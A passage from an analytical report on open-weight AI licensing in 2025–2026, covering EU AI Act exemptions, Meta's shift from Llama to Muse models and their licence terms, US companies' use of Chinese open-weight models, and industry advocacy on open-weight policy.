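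In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission listed restrictions that would disqualify a licence, including limits based on the number of users and requirements to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama's threshold of 700 million users is a clear example of the first. But the Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

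The Open Source Initiative rejects any ban on a field of use, while the Commission might accept a narrow one, such as a ban on building weapons. Much of Meta's acceptable use policy is broader, so it is unclear how much would qualify. An OpenRAIL licence with a short list of safety-related bans could have a better chance. In effect, the Commission is more tolerant of the rules Alibaba left out when it copied Meta's licence in 2023 than of the commercial terms Alibaba kept.

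The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so it would have been above the threshold whatever its licence. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes the exemption as stopping exactly where frontier models start. A developer can therefore benefit from choosing Apache 2.0 for a small model, but not in the same way for its largest. This fits how several companies divided their licences in 2026, though they also had commercial reasons for doing so.

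### Meta's releases in late 2026

Meta's influence would be more likely to last if the company still followed the practices it introduced. Zuckerberg predicted in his letter that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they did not. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions, and Meta then reorganised its AI laboratories. The reorganised laboratories' first model was Muse Spark.

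Meta's developer site still lists and documents Llama 3 and Llama 4, but shows no newer Llama. Meta doesn't appear to have announced an end to the family, though in practice its new work goes into Muse.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Before August | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Meta would not say whether it would release them |
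| Muse Wonder | October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open, Muse Model License |

Meta now opens models that are somewhat behind its best, whereas in July 2024 it released the weights of the largest Llama it had. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2, although Meta had already released version 1.3 on its own service. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is version 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on a widely used index of model ability by about one point. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons for Meta's approach to Muse Wonder.

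In 2024, The Star described doubters who thought Meta had embraced openness because it was late to AI and wanted to disrupt companies that were ahead. A company with that motive has less reason to give its models away once it catches up. Zuckerberg had also written that openness suited Meta because selling access to models was not its business. Meta now sells access through the Meta Model API.

The licence for Muse Spark Open keeps some of Llama's terms. Lambert summarises it as follows:

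- Products must display "Built with Muse".
- A company whose whole business earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence to use the model in its products.
- Users must accept an acceptable use policy.
- The terms also reach derived models and outputs, which makes it uncertain whether developers can safely use the model to generate training data.

Companies may use the model for internal research and applications. The display rule and the use policy continue Meta's earlier practice. But the revenue limit is new for Meta, and Moonshot AI and Mistral had used the same figure in their 2025 licences. Because the figure is a round number, the match is weaker evidence of copying than Databricks' use of 700 million was. Even so, Meta seems to have adopted a practice its competitors had started.

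The new limit affects far more companies than the old one, because thousands of companies earn more than $240 million a year and hardly any have 700 million monthly users. The new limit is also broader than Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3, which requires a separate agreement only from companies that host the model for others.

Lambert expects many companies to ignore the Muse licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Meta had a similar display rule for Llama and Moonshot has tried one for Kimi, but by Lambert's account almost nobody complies. The display rule is the clearest example of a clause that several companies thought worth including but that did not become a norm, because most of the people it applied to ignored it, apparently without consequences.

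### Chinese models in American companies

Meta's position also depends on whether businesses use its models. In November 2026, two US House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

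IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought one of them would take six months to replace. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

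The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that businesses chose these models for their cost, performance and flexibility, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. The committees were arguing for a national programme to build one, and their sample of three companies is small. But Lambert, who favours open models and has different concerns, similarly writes that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model the American company Reflection announced the same week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

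Meta may win some of these users back. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even when the Chinese models come out first. But Meta's licence could make this harder. Airbnb earns much more than $20 million a month, so according to Lambert's summary of the licence, it would need Meta's permission to use Muse Spark Open in its customer assistant. It already runs Qwen there and pays only for its own computing.

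A company can use a model without adopting its developer's view of openness. Airbnb's engineers, for example, may know little about Alibaba's safety practices. Popularity affects norms indirectly, because developers watch the competitors that are taking their users. That gave them a reason to read Meta's documents in 2023, but by 2026 they had more reason to read those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

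### Others who could set expectations

Chinese developers are the most obvious candidates, but they don't agree on licensing. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) compares five of them. Moonshot and Alibaba added revenue limits to their largest models. MiniMax had banned commercial use of M2.7 but relaxed this to a $20 million limit for M3. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro and instead raised its own peak prices by 350%, relying on low costs to compete with other hosts. Zhipu also kept MIT for GLM-5.3-Flash, hoping to attract more developers.

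It is also unclear whether revenue limits will bring in much money. Huxiu notes that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of access to models, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the limits. The important negotiations are with the big American cloud companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot is seeking a share of their revenue from the model. If all three agreed, other developers would have a strong reason to ask for the same. If they refused and hosted DeepSeek's models instead, the MIT licence would look like the better choice.

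OpenAI set a demanding example for safety testing when it retrained gpt-oss to behave as badly as it could, but few developers have followed it. OpenAI may have more influence on policy as part of a group. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights too early. Zhang (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed later, and that the number of signatories reached 133 within four days. Anthropic, which does not release its models' weights, did not sign.

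Nvidia also launched an alliance on open and secure AI that month with 37 other members, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, so it benefits whichever developer they choose. Zuckerberg separately called for changes to American open-weight policy on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, as Scott (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal. Meta remains a prominent advocate, but many other companies now make the same case.

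Governments have powers that these companies lack. The Commission can decide which licences qualify for an exemption and fine developers that wrongly claim one. The House committees can only recommend laws, but they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and have companies keep an inventory of the AI components in their products. These measures would lead buyers to expect to know a model's country of origin, which Meta's 2023 documents did not cover.

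Standards bodies and model hubs have less formal power, but they still influence developers. Meta adopted MLCommons's hazard categories for Llama Guard. Almost every developer discussed here publishes its models on Hugging Face, which doesn't write its users' licences or run their safety tests. But when Hugging Face adds a field to its model upload form, thousands of people who have never read a Llama licence start filling it in.
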